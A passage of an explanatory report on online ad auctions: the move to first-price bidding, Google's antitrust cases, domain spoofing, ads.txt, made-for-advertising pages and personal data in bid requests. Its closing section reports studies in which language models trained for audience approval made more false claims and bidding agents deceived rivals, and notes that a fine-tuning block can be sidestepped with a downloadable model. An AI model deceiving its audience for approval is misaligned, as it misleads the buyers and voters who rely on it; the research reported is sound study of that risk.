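Until about 2018, most ad exchanges ran second-price auctions, in which an advertiser could safely bid whatever an ad was worth to it. By 2020, nearly all the large exchanges charged winners their full bids, so advertisers had to work out how far below an ad's value to bid. Competition between exchanges is the leading explanation for the switch. How much advertisers lost depends on how honestly the exchanges had run the old auctions.

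### When it is safe to bid one's true value

Suppose an ad is worth $5 to an advertiser. (Prices here are per thousand showings.) In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid. If the best rival bid is $3, the advertiser wins with any bid above $3 and pays $3. If the best rival bid is $6, the advertiser could win only by paying $6 for something worth $5. Since its own bid affects only whether it wins, it can't do better than to bid exactly $5, and it doesn't need to know anything about its rivals.

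In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so an advertiser that bids its true value gains nothing even when it wins. *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020) gives the example of an ad worth $10 to one bidder when the next-highest bid is $1. The bidder would win with either $1.01 or $10, but would gain $8.99 from the lower bid and nothing from the higher one. Bidding below one's value is called bid shading. But bidders don't see each other's bids, and one that shades too much loses the ad.

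A small model shows how much to shade. Two advertisers compete, and each one's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. If the rival bids half its value, a bid of *b* (up to $5) wins whenever the rival's value is below 2*b*, which has a probability of *b*/5. An advertiser with value *v* then gains on average

(*v* − *b*) × *b*/5,

which is largest when *b* = *v*/2. So if both bid half their value, neither can do better by changing. For an advertiser with a value of $5, the results are as follows.

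| | Bid | Chance of winning | Average price when it wins | Average gain per auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Second-price, true value** | $5.00 | 50% | $2.50 | $1.25 |
| **First-price, shaded bid** | $2.50 | 50% | $2.50 | $1.25 |
| **First-price, true value** | $5.00 | 100% | $5.00 | $0 |

The advertiser does equally well in the top two rows. This is an instance of the revenue equivalence theorem, under which both formats bring in the same average revenue, given certain conditions, once bidders have adjusted. In the bottom row, the advertiser keeps bidding as it did before the switch and loses its whole gain.

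### Header bidding and the exchange that forwards too little

Publishers used to offer their ad space to one exchange at a time, in an arrangement known as the waterfall. If no buyer on the first exchange would pay a set price, the publisher's software tried the next one. An advertiser on a later exchange might have been willing to pay much more, but could not bid if an earlier exchange had already sold the space.

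Header bidding, which spread from about 2015, lets a publisher request bids from several exchanges at once. Code in the web page's header sends the requests, and the publisher's software compares the prices that come back. At first, most exchanges still ran their own second-price auctions and forwarded the clearing price, which is the price the winner would pay.

Suppose exchange A has bids of $5 and $3, and exchange B has bids of $4 and $3.80. A forwards its clearing price of $3 and B forwards $3.80, so B wins the ad slot and A earns no fee, even though A had the highest bid. If A instead forwards the full $5 and charges its advertiser that amount, A wins.

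Suppose the bids are swapped in the next auction, with $5 and $3 on B and $4 and $3.80 on A. The table shows which exchange wins over the two auctions if advertisers don't change their bids.

| | B forwards its second price | B forwards its full bid |
|---|---|---|
| **A forwards its second price** | One win each | B wins both |
| **A forwards its full bid** | A wins both | One win each |

Once A switches, B loses both ads until it switches too. After that they again win one each, and neither can return to the old format without losing both ads. Unlike the two brokers that dropped their checks, the exchanges are not clearly worse off as a pair. Each ad now sells for $5 instead of $3.80, though advertisers won't keep bidding $5 for long.

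The example probably exaggerates how often the highest bidder lost. Large buyers bid on many exchanges at once, and if the advertiser with a value of $5 had also bid through B, it would have won there and paid $4. Still, *Fast Rate Learning in Stochastic First Price Bidding* (2021) gives a similar reason for the switch, that second-price auctions combined with header bidding would have made the allocation of ads unfair.

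In principle, an industry-wide rule could have kept it safe for advertisers to bid their true value. Every exchange would have forwarded its highest bids, and the overall winner would have paid the second-highest bid across all exchanges, which is $4 in the example. All the exchanges would have had to take part, and advertisers would have had to trust whoever ran the final auction not to invent a rival bid of $4.90.

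### Was competition the cause?

Despotakis, Ravi and Sayedi (2021) modelled this sequence in *First-Price Auctions in Online Display Advertising*. Publishers gain by moving from the waterfall to header bidding, and exchanges respond by adopting first-price auctions to raise the prices they forward. In the model's only equilibrium, all the exchanges switch, though more direct competition may leave some earning less than when they all used second-price auctions. The exchanges also become more interchangeable and can no longer charge buyers a fee. An exchange that earned less after the switch would have reason to vote for a rule that kept second-price auctions.

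*Why Do Competitive Markets Converge to First-Price Auctions?* (2020) reaches the same outcome with a different model, in which buyers bid in many auctions at once and exchanges choose their formats to get a larger share of the total revenue. Whenever some exchanges have not adopted first-price auctions, at least one of them can increase its share by doing so. The only equilibrium is therefore for every exchange to use first-price auctions.

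The models explain why competition would lead exchanges to switch, but they don't establish that it did. The timing is consistent with that explanation, since the exchanges switched after header bidding spread. Most of the largest exchanges switched between 2018 and 2020, according to *Optimizing Floors in First Price Auctions* (2023), which studied Yahoo's advertising business. Google announced its switch in March 2019 and made it that September. *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* names header bidding as one of several causes, along with advertisers' demands for transparency and sellers' concerns about revenue.

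Exchanges might also have switched to earn more, whether or not they had rivals. In the evidence, no exchange says that it wanted to keep second-price auctions but gave in for fear of losing business. Google's stated reason, quoted in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), was to "help advertisers by simplifying how they buy online ads." The change made buying more complicated for advertisers that had been bidding their true value.

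### How advertisers learned to bid less

Most advertisers leave the bidding to a demand-side platform, a company whose software bids in thousands of auctions a second for many clients. To shade a bid, the software estimates from past auctions how often each possible bid would win. If an ad is worth $5, it might estimate that a bid of $2 wins 20 per cent of the time, $3 wins 50 per cent and $4 wins 80 per cent. The average gains are 60 cents, $1 and 80 cents, so the software bids $3.

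These estimates require records of many won and lost auctions, which a platform with thousands of clients has but a small advertiser bidding for itself lacks. Neither needed such records in second-price auctions. If every advertiser buys equally good shading software, none gains an advantage over the others, much like the trading firms that all bought faster equipment.

Constant adjustment can also make prices unstable. *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* (2023) describes an advertising system whose designers rejected first-price auctions partly for this reason. In early first-price auctions for search ads, advertisers outbid one another by a cent at a time until one gave up and lowered its bid, and then bids began rising again. Amazon's sellers followed the reverse pattern, with price wars that pushed prices down and resets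 that raised them.

*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on how bidders responded to the change. Publishers in the data switched to first-price auctions at different times, so those that had switched could be compared with those that had not. In the paper's first version, the price per ad sold immediately rose by 35 to 75 per cent after a switch, evidently because advertisers had not shaded their bids enough.

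When other publishers switched later, the increase tended to fade over time, roughly as revenue equivalence predicts. According to a revised version from July 2026, how much the increase faded depends on the statistical method. The study left out publishers that used header bidding, so it provides good evidence on how bidders adapted to a new format but little evidence on whether competition through header bidding caused the switch.

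*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* also cites research that found lower bids after the switch, and notes that some exchanges reported significant losses of revenue. This fits Despotakis, Ravi and Sayedi's prediction that some exchanges would regret the outcome. Buyers everywhere needed time to adapt, and until they did, publishers and exchanges collected what buyers overpaid.

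### Had exchanges already undermined the old auctions?

This account assumes that advertisers in a second-price auction paid the second price, but they often had no way to check. An exchange that received bids of $5 and $3 knew both before it announced a price. It could claim that the runner-up had bid $4.90 and charge the winner that amount instead of $3 without the winner finding out.

Price floors gave exchanges a less blatant way to do this. A floor is the lowest price a seller will accept. If the seller sets it at $4 in advance, the winner in the example legitimately pays $4 instead of $3. But if the exchange sets the floor after reading the bids, it can charge the winner almost the full $5. Advertisers complained about floors, which sellers had introduced because second-price auctions often earned much less than first-price ones. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions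 via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) argues that floors were often opaque and that a desire for transparency led the major exchanges to change format.

Hidden fees were another complaint. An exchange could charge the advertiser $4, pass on $3 to the publisher and tell neither what the other had paid or received. In 2017, *The Guardian* sued the exchange Rubicon Project over buyer fees that the newspaper said it had not known about. The two settled the following year, by which time Rubicon had dropped those fees. It may have done so because of the lawsuit, the kind of competition in Despotakis, Ravi and Sayedi's model, or both.

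*Credible Auctions: A Trilemma* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) explains why this kind of cheating is hard to prevent. It calls an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in ways that no bidder could detect. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) summarises Akbarpour and Li's result for single-item auctions in which the seller has set the price floor that maximises its revenue.

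| | Takes a single round of bids | Safe to bid true value | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second-price** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **First-price** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Ascending** | No | Yes | Yes |

A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows its own bid and will notice if it pays anything else. In an ascending auction, the kind often used to sell paintings, the price rises until only one bidder is left, so bidders can see when to stop. But this can take many rounds, and an ad exchange has only a fraction of a second. First-price and second-price auctions are both fast enough, and exchanges moved from the second-price format, which protects inexperienced bidders, to the first-price format, which protects bidders who distrust the exchange.

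Later research weakens the case for first-price auctions somewhat. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) considers a seller with private information, who can gain by manipulating the price floor or the timing during the auction. In that setting, only the ascending auction remains credible. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) finds that a credible auction guarantees only a weak form of protection against sellers who enter fake bids. An advertiser in a first-price auction knows what it paid, but it still may not know how much of that reached the publisher.

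The trade-off is not absolute either. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* proposes that bidders first send locked bids that nobody can read or alter, then unlock them in a second round. The auctioneer can't tailor a fake bid to the real ones because it must commit to the fake before seeing them. An exchange that wanted bidders to be able to bid their true value safely could have tried something like this, though it would have had to fit two rounds of messages into the time available for one. Charging winners their full bid was much simpler and also won the exchange more ads.

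### What the courts found about Google

The American case against Google provides better evidence of an exchange owner bending the rules. Google owns both the largest ad exchange, AdX, and the leading ad server, which is the software publishers use to decide which ad to show. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and tied the two products together. She dismissed a further claim about networks for advertisers.

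Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, a critical commentary on the case, names three of the policies that strengthened the monopoly:

- **First Look** let AdX buy an ad before other exchanges could compete for it.
- **Last Look** let AdX see the best price from header bidding before it made its own offer.
- **Unified Pricing Rules**, introduced in 2019, stopped publishers from setting a higher floor for AdX than for other exchanges.

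Last Look may also help explain why Google was among the last to switch. Suppose AdX has bids of $5 and $3, and the best price from header bidding is $3.80. An ordinary second-price exchange would submit the second-highest bid, $3, and lose. AdX could use $3.80 as a floor and, because its top bid was higher, win the ad for about that price. Google could therefore keep its second-price auction without the disadvantage that pushed its rivals to abandon theirs. It ended Last Look when it moved to first-price auctions.

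These policies mainly harmed publishers and rival exchanges. They are evidence that the owner of an auction will use its position when it can, but they don't show that exchanges in general charged advertisers false second prices. Publishers adopted header bidding partly to escape Google's privileges, so Google's dominance helped to create the intense competition among the other exchanges.

### The remedies in America and Europe

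On 2 September 2026 Brinkema refused to break up Google's advertising business and instead ordered changes in its conduct. She rejected the sale of AdX, open-sourcing the ad server's final auction code, and a possible later sale of the rest of the ad server. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her as calling divestiture "neither realistic nor needed."

Google must connect AdX and its ad server to Prebid, the open-source software behind most header bidding, and AdX must send real-time bids to competing ad servers. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Google also agreed to disclose how its auctions work and promised that its advertiser tool would not discriminate when bidding. The department called this substantial relief, though it had asked for much more. Montoya replied that most of these measures were uncontroversial and that their success would depend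 on enforcement. The judge had also limited them to six years, not the 15 the government wanted, and rejected nearly all the provisions against retaliation.

A month later, the two sides still disagreed on the details. Their joint draft of the final judgment, filed on 2 October, included both versions of any disputed wording. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, reported that Google's version could also make publishers outside the United States wait up to 24 months. The two sides also disagreed about the powers of the court's monitor. Brinkema had not signed the draft by 6 October.

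Appeals could cause further delays. The Justice Department did not rule out challenging the refusal to order a break-up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reported that publishers suing Google in New York over the same technology had urged the judge not to let Google pause a scheduled trial, arguing that Google's own appeal would not disrupt their case.

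The European Commission had taken a harder line a year earlier. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own exchange, including by giving AdX advance notice of the rival bid it had to beat. Google said it would appeal. On the day of the American ruling, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the Commission holds that only the sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem. The court and the Commission therefore broadly agree on what Google did but disagree about whether a company with a stake on both sides of an auction can be made to run it fairly.

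### Did small advertisers lose a real protection?

If exchanges had already been taking nearly the full bid through floors and fees, the end of second-price auctions would have cost advertisers very little. An advertiser that bid its full value of $5 and paid $4.90 in a second-price auction would pay $5 in a first-price auction if it kept the same bid. The switch would even have helped advertisers, since they can lower their bids when they know they will pay the full amount.

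Goke and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the idea that exchanges were already collecting close to the full bid. If they had been, changing the format could not have raised prices by a third or more. In the first example, where the bids are $5 and $3, moving from the second price to the first raises the price by 67 per cent, which is within the range they found. So for the publishers they studied, the second-price rule was still saving advertisers a good deal of money. Floors and fees may have left advertisers with much less protection on the exchanges that prompted the complaints, but nobody has measured how common such practices were.

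The second-price auction therefore probably did protect bidders, but unreliably, and bidders could not verify the protection. Competition convincingly explains why the exchanges dropped it. This explanation has stronger theoretical support than those in most of the earlier cases, but little testimony from the firms involved. It is much less clear that the participants as a whole would have preferred the old auctions. Publishers wanted header bidding, many advertisers wanted prices they could check, and average prices seem to have moved back toward their old level after a costly period of adjustment.

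Small advertisers now depend on their bidding software to protect them from overpaying, as the second-price rules used to do. A business that buys ads through Google's tool doesn't have to understand bid shading, because the tool chooses the bids. But the business can't easily tell whether the tool has shaded them enough, and Google also runs the exchange, which earns more when bids are high.

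## Fake sites, low-quality pages and personal data in ad auctions

Bidders in an ad auction can bid only on the information they have about the page and the reader, whether the winner pays its own bid or the runner-up's. For years, they had no reliable way to check which site an ad would appear on. They still learn little about whether the page is worth reading, yet they receive personal data that the reader may never have agreed to share. Competition is more to blame for some of these three problems than for others.

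### From page load to ad

When a reader opens a news article, code on the page contacts an ad exchange. The auction then runs as follows:

1. The exchange sends bidders a bid request. It gives the name of the site, the size of the ad space and details about the reader, which may include a device identifier and a location.
2. Each bidder's software predicts how likely the reader is to click. If a click is worth $2 and the software expects one click per 500 views, it values the space at $4 per thousand views.
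3. The exchange picks a winner. As Bashir, Arshad and colleagues (2019), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard*, explain, the winner may be another exchange that holds an auction of its own, so several companies can stand between the publisher and the advertiser.
4. Once the winning ad appears, a verification company's code records whether it was viewable, meaning that enough of it was on screen for long enough, and whether the visitor seemed to be a person or a program.

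The advertiser therefore knows the price, the predicted clicks and the viewability. None of these steps proves that the page belongs to the site named in the request, or that anyone would choose to read it. The request may include a record of the reader's consent, but bidders receive that record together with the personal data, so the exchange has to trust them to use the data only as the reader agreed.

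### Why cheap views push out good pages

Advertisers often judge a campaign by how many viewable ads it bought per dollar, because sales are hard to trace to a single ad. The invented figures below compare a news page with a slideshow of celebrities' houses.

| | News page | Slideshow |
|---|---|---|
| **Price per 1,000 ads** | $6.00 | $2.40 |
| **Share viewable** | 60% | 80% |
| **Cost per 1,000 viewable ads** | $10 | $3 |
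| **Sales per 1,000 viewable ads** | 5 | 1 |
| **Cost per sale** | $2 | $3 |

A buyer who looks only at the cost of viewable ads chooses the slideshow, although each sale costs them a dollar more there. The news site then has to cut its prices, crowd more ads onto its pages or spend less on reporting.

The slideshow's owner can afford to buy visitors by advertising on other sites. Suppose each visitor costs 5 cents. One who clicks through 20 pages with five ads each sees 100 ads, which bring in 24 cents. A news article with five ads earns 3 cents per visitor, so its publisher would lose money buying readers at that price.

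People in the business describe this kind of pressure. The investigations firm Kroll conducted 35 interviews, mostly with intermediaries, for the *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), which was commissioned by the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body. A manager at an advertising agency said that agencies' "aggressive desire to continually win business" had created a race to the bottom. A consultant said that if one source of ad space cost 20 per cent more than another, they would cut it because they couldn't tell what the extra money bought.

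This testimony about competition is more direct than any offered for the change of auction format. But the sources are anonymous, and the agencies are partly responding to their clients, who often tie an agency's bonus to the savings it achieves. An advertiser could change that contract without waiting for its rivals, so it is less constrained by competition than the two brokers.

### Fake *Financial Times* pages

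Advertisers pay more for space on well-known sites, so fraudsters put a famous site's name on bid requests from an obscure site, or from no site at all. This is called domain spoofing. Bashir and colleagues mention an operation called Methbot that imitated more than 6,000 publishers and made $5 million a day.

In 2017 the *Financial Times* looked for fake ad space sold under its name. According to Digiday's *The FT warns advertisers after discovering high levels of domain spoofing*, the newspaper found fake display space on 10 exchanges, fake video space on 15, and 300 accounts claiming to sell its space. Fraudsters offered as much FT video space in one day as the real site had in a month. The newspaper valued the fake space at £1 million a month.

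News UK, which publishes *The Times* and *The Sun*, ran a blackout test in December of that year, between 3 and 5 am. Digiday's *News UK finds high levels of domain spoofing* reported 2.9 million bids an hour for fake space on the two sites. News UK estimated that advertisers were wasting £700,000 a month.

Both publishers had an interest in showing that fraudsters were taking money meant for them, and a monthly estimate based on two hours before dawn is weak. The FT's main finding is more reliable because the FT didn't sell video ads through automated auctions, so any such ad space offered under its name had to be fake.

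Spoofing is fraud, but exchanges earned fees on the fake space too. An exchange that rejected suspicious requests would have lost some of that income to less careful rivals. However, the exchanges could evidently act when somebody complained. Digiday's *The Financial Times got 24 ad exchanges to stop spoofing its site* reports that the FT spent $500 on supposed FT space at the end of October and found that 24 of the 25 exchanges had stopped selling fakes. This suggests that inattention mattered at least as much as fear of losing business, though blocking one newspaper's name is easy and does not show that the exchanges could have verified every site.

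### How ads.txt works

Before 2017, bidders had no list of who was allowed to sell a site's ad space. In May of that year, the IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, introduced ads.txt, a public text file that a publisher places on its own site. Each line names an exchange, gives the seller's account number there, and states whether the publisher controls the account directly or has authorised a reseller.

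Suppose a newspaper's file lists only account 1234 at exchange A, and a bid request offers the newspaper's ad space through account 9876 at exchange B. The bidder's software, which has already downloaded the file, finds no matching line and does not bid. A fraudster who copies the newspaper's name still can't add a line to the file, because it is on the newspaper's own site.

The file costs a publisher little, but it is useful only if buyers check it. In the autumn of 2017, the trade blog post *State of Ads.txt Adoption* (2017) found the file on 12.8 per cent of 1,930 popular sites that sold ads. By 1 November, less than six weeks later, the share was 44 per cent, and the post attributed most of the rise to Google's buying software. Google later announced that by December 2018, buyers on its exchange would purchase only verified space unless they opted out. A publisher without a file then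 risked losing many of its bids.

No law was necessary, because the companies that had to act also benefited. Publishers protected their names, and buyers avoided paying for ads on fake sites. Google's market power, which a court later found partly illegal, also helped. A small exchange with the same policy could hardly have persuaded so many publishers to act.

### What ads.txt leaves open

Bashir and colleagues looked for the file on the 100,000 most visited websites from January 2018 to April 2019. Among sites that showed auctioned ads, the share with a file rose from 46.6 per cent in April 2018 to 62.3 per cent a year later. The share was 87 per cent among the thousand most popular sites and 3 per cent among the thousand least popular.

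They also had a browser visit the sites, recorded which companies' servers passed each ad along, and checked the sellers against each site's file. The share of sites where every recorded seller was authorised rose from 46 to 77 per cent over the same year. Breaches tended to occur later in the chain of resales, among less reputable companies.

These results show that publishers and traders increasingly followed the standard, but they do not measure spoofing, because the browser visited genuine sites and a spoofed ad appears on another site or nowhere. About 41 per cent of the sites that sold through Google's exchange still had no file, so buyers on the exchange could buy ad space they had no way to verify.

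The file doesn't stop an authorised reseller from cheating. Digiday reported that middlemen can repackage display space as video, which sells for more, and that some resellers ask publishers to list them despite having no relationship with them. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022) examines pooling, in which sites share a seller's account. If a respectable site and a disreputable one share an account, a buyer may not know which of them it is paying.

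A companion file, sellers.json, lists the businesses behind an exchange's accounts. But *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) cites research that found low adoption and serious misrepresentation, and adds that nobody enforces these standards properly.

A genuine site can also sell low-quality ad space under its own name. Adalytics' *Does Forbes operate “made for advertising” pages and transact mis-declared ad inventory?* reported that Forbes appeared to have run made-for-advertising pages on a separate part of its site for almost seven years, with ads from hundreds of major brands. An ads.txt check would not have flagged the pages, because they belonged to Forbes.

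### Pages made for advertising

The ad industry calls a site "made for advertising" if its main purpose is to show ads to visitors it has paid to attract. Typical signs are a high ratio of ads to content, ads that reload every few seconds, and slideshows that spread one story over many pages.

The ANA's 2023 study examined 35.5 billion ads that 21 large advertisers had bought for $123 million. Websites on a list of 4,500 known made-for-advertising sites carried 21 per cent of the ads and received 15 per cent of the money, so an ad there cost about a third less than one elsewhere. The average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, far more than anyone could look at.

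The ANA estimated the waste at $13 billion a year by applying the 15 per cent to a worldwide market of $88 billion. This assumes that other advertisers resembled the 21 in the study, which is doubtful. Another 46 had wanted to take part but couldn't get their records from the intermediaries in time, because of legal and other obstacles. The 21 that got their records may also have supervised their spending better, in which case the share wasted across the whole market was above 15 per cent.

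Competition on price explains part of this spending, but quality measures also failed to screen out these sites. According to *Leading Trade Groups Define “Made for Advertising” Websites*, an announcement from the British advertisers' association ISBA, the sites have good viewability and little bot traffic, and their content is usually "brand-safe", meaning it won't embarrass an advertiser. A slideshow of houses easily meets that last standard, although a war report can fail it.

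### A steep fall, and AI slop

Spending on these sites fell sharply after the study. The table gives the share of advertisers' spending as first reported for each period.

| Period | Share of spending |
|---|---|
| **September 2022 to January 2023** | 15% |
| **First quarter of 2025** | 2.3% |
| **Second quarter of 2025** | 0.8% |
| **Third quarter of 2025** | 0.39% |
| **First quarter of 2026** | 1.1% |

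The figures for early 2025 come from Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, which also reported that some advertisers still spent as much as 28.7 per cent on such sites. ANA (2025) gave the third-quarter figure, and ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) gave the latest one. The 2026 edition puts the share for all of 2025 at 0.4 to 0.6 per cent, which doesn't match the earlier announcements.

The fall is real but probably smaller than it looks, because the later figures come from different advertisers, who volunteered to have their spending monitored, and include ads on internet television. Websites received only 42.3 per cent of the spending in early 2026. If that portion included all the made-for-advertising sites, they received about 2.6 per cent of website spending. The August 2026 announcement of the second-quarter results included no separate figure.

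A newer form of the problem is "AI slop", mass-produced pages that are generated mainly by AI and have little value to readers. TAG (2026), an industry group that fights advertising fraud, and the ANA found that it received between 1.3 and 2.4 per cent of ad spending on the open web. About 88 per cent of AI slop also counted as made for advertising.

| | AI slop | Other pages |
|---|---|---|
| **Viewable ads** | 77.2% | 74.9% |
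| **Traffic from programs and other invalid sources** | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| **Cost per 1,000 ads that met the quality measures** | $7.08 | $6.15 |

Buyers paid more for ads on low-quality pages, so a desire for cheap ads cannot be the whole explanation. They were paying for good scores, which a worthless page can earn even if no reader likes it. Adding more measures of the same kind would probably not help much.

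### Lists of bad sites and good sites

An advertiser can give its bidding software an exclusion list of sites to avoid, but new sites cost very little to set up. The 2023 study used a list of 4,500 sites, and three years later TAG found AI slop on 11,552 domains. The lists can also include real publishers. Ebiquity's *Row over MFA label for publishers hits boiling point* points out that a news site with enough intrusive ads and bought visitors will receive the MFA label however good its journalism is. It also notes that verification companies have a conflict of interest because they generally earn a fee on each ad they measure, including ads on bad sites.

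With an inclusion list, the software bids only on sites that somebody has approved. The ANA recommended this in 2023 because a few hundred sites can reach most of an advertiser's audience. The 500 largest sites in its study had half the fraud rate of the group of smallest sites. TAG later found almost no AI slop at known publishers. Inclusion lists also exclude small, honest sites that nobody has approved yet, and the ANA warned advertisers to treat these fairly.

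Either kind of list mainly saves the advertiser's own money, so an advertiser can adopt one without being put at a disadvantage by rivals that don't. This may be why spending on made-for-advertising sites fell so far without a uniform rule.

### Personal data for bidders that lose

An exchange has to describe the reader before it receives any bids, so every bidder gets the data, including those that lose. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2022) estimated that the industry shares what people in the United States and Europe are viewing and where they are 178 trillion times a year. This comes to 747 times a day for the average American, or about once every two minutes, and 376 times a day for the average European. Google alone allowed 4,698 companies to receive such data about Americans.

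The ICCL is suing the industry in several countries and calls the practice "the biggest data breach ever recorded." Its figures measure how often companies send data, not how often anyone misuses that data.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the American data broker Mobilewalla of collecting data from ad auctions and keeping the data even when it lost the auction. Between 2018 and June 2020, 60 per cent of the company's location data came from bidding exchanges, according to MediaPost's *FTC Restricts Mobilewalla From Collecting RTB Location Data*. One client allegedly used the data to identify nurses it could poach from competing health centres. The FTC's *Mobilewalla Complaint* also alleges that the company grouped pregnant women for targeting and tried to track union organisers.

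The exchanges' rules already prohibited using auction data for anything other than advertising. But FTC staff noted experts' warnings that few if any technical controls stop bidders from keeping the data they receive. In January 2025 the agency finalized an order that bans Mobilewalla from collecting auction data for any purpose except taking part in the auctions. The case was the first in which the FTC alleged that this practice was unfair. The order binds only Mobilewalla, so it would change other brokers' behaviour only if they feared a similar case.

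Mobilewalla allegedly broke the rules without being forced to by rivals. But competition may explain why exchanges send so much data. Advertisers bid more for a reader they recognise, so an exchange that withheld the reader's identity would probably receive lower bids and lose publishers to other exchanges. This is plausible, but neither the FTC nor the ICCL material includes an example of an exchange that tried sending less data and lost business. The argument applies less to Google, whose customers could not easily leave.

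### Consent banners and the Belgian rulings

European websites use consent banners to ask readers for permission to use their personal data. Many of these banners run on a system designed by IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising. The system stores the reader's choices in a short code called a TC String, which advertising companies can read to see what the reader has allowed. The code cannot block a company from using the data in other ways.

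The Belgian Data Protection Authority ruled against the system in February 2022. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that a TC String can itself be personal data. On 14 May 2025, a Brussels appeal court annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds but endorsed its reasoning and confirmed a €250,000 fine, according to the Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025). DLA Piper's *Brussels Court of Appeal rules on IAB Europe and the TC String* (2025) summarised the finding as a failure to comply fully with EU data protection law.

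The court did not hold IAB Europe jointly responsible for what happens to data within OpenRTB, the technical standard for bid requests, so the association could present the ruling as a partial victory. *Belgian ruling on IAB Europe’s adtech consent framework divides opinion* (Tar, 2025) reported that the two sides still disagreed about whether the consent system itself was illegal.

A reader relying on a consent banner has a much harder task than an advertiser relying on an exclusion list. The advertiser can see afterwards where its ads ran and change the list. A reader who clicks "reject" has no practical way to find out whether thousands of companies obeyed, and can't take business away from those that didn't. Unlike drivers, who chose who tested their cars, readers also don't choose the bidders.

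Removing identifiers and precise locations from bid requests would be a more dependable remedy, because bidders cannot keep data they never receive. If advertisers do pay more for recognisable readers, a small exchange that did this alone would lose business, so every exchange would have to be bound by the same rule. Google might be able to move first, as it did with ads.txt, but this time it would give up revenue to protect people who aren't its customers.

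## Experiments in which AI agents compete

In a simulation, researchers can give an AI agent the same task with and without competitors to see how competition changes its behaviour. An AI agent here is a system built on an AI model that buys, sells or negotiates for someone. Researchers can't run this test in a real market, where they can't, for example, remove a small ad exchange's rivals to see whether it would send out less personal data. Few researchers have made the comparison in simulations, and most experiments instead put agents in one competitive market and vary the model, the training or the instructions. These experiments show how agents behave among rivals, but not how much of that behaviour the rivals cause.

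### Models trained to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to please an audience and measured whether they became less honest. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For sales, the training had three steps:

1. The model read a product description and wrote two different pitches.
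2. Twenty simulated customers, each played by another language model with its own short biography, chose the pitch they preferred and gave their reasons.
3. El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that the majority chose. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' reasons.

They then tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task. Simulated audiences chose between messages from the trained and untrained versions, and a third model checked the messages for false claims. The table gives the results for text feedback.

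| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

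False claims rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model called a watch case soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. A buyer could discover this only after paying, and Shapiro expected sellers to reduce quality in that situation.

Some of the percentage increases in the paper reflect small absolute changes. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 57 per cent, from about 9 to 15 in 1,024. Qwen also won almost no extra sales, so it gained little by being less honest. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

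The paper's summary also pairs figures from different models or training methods. It sets a 4.9 per cent gain in votes beside a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, but the first comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. Its sales figures combine two training methods. The pairs in the table are safer to compare because each row describes one model trained with one method.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches still increased, by 18 per cent on average, but election disinformation did not change on average. When real people compared Llama's product descriptions, they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases. The gain in sales was therefore not just a quirk of the simulated customers, though the test does not show that false claims caused it.

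### What the training rewarded

The experiment involved very little rivalry. During training, both pitches came from the same model, and nobody lost business when a pitch lost. A monopolist that trained its model on customers' preferences in this way would get the same result. The likely cause is that training rewarded approval from an audience that could not check the facts.

El and Zou could have separated the two explanations by training a third group of models on customers' ratings of single pitches, without any contest. If those models had become just as dishonest, the contest would have been irrelevant. Competition may still give firms a reason to train their models on customer feedback, since a seller whose model wins 56 per cent of contests takes customers from the others. Honesty could plausibly be lost as a safety margin this way, but the experiment did not include firms choosing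 how to train their models.

El and Zou found one working safeguard. OpenAI's training service rejected the job when they tried to train a model on election material, but it had no comparable block for sales or social media. Such a block applies to all of a provider's customers, but a campaign can get around it by using a model that anyone can download.

Deception also has to help agents win before competition can spread it. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that bid against each other deceived at a rate above 84 per cent without encouragement. Telling them that deception was allowed made them deceive more but did not help them win. That result is for agents that had not yet improved through repeated bidding, which the study found could amplify deception.

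### Buying agents that take the first offer

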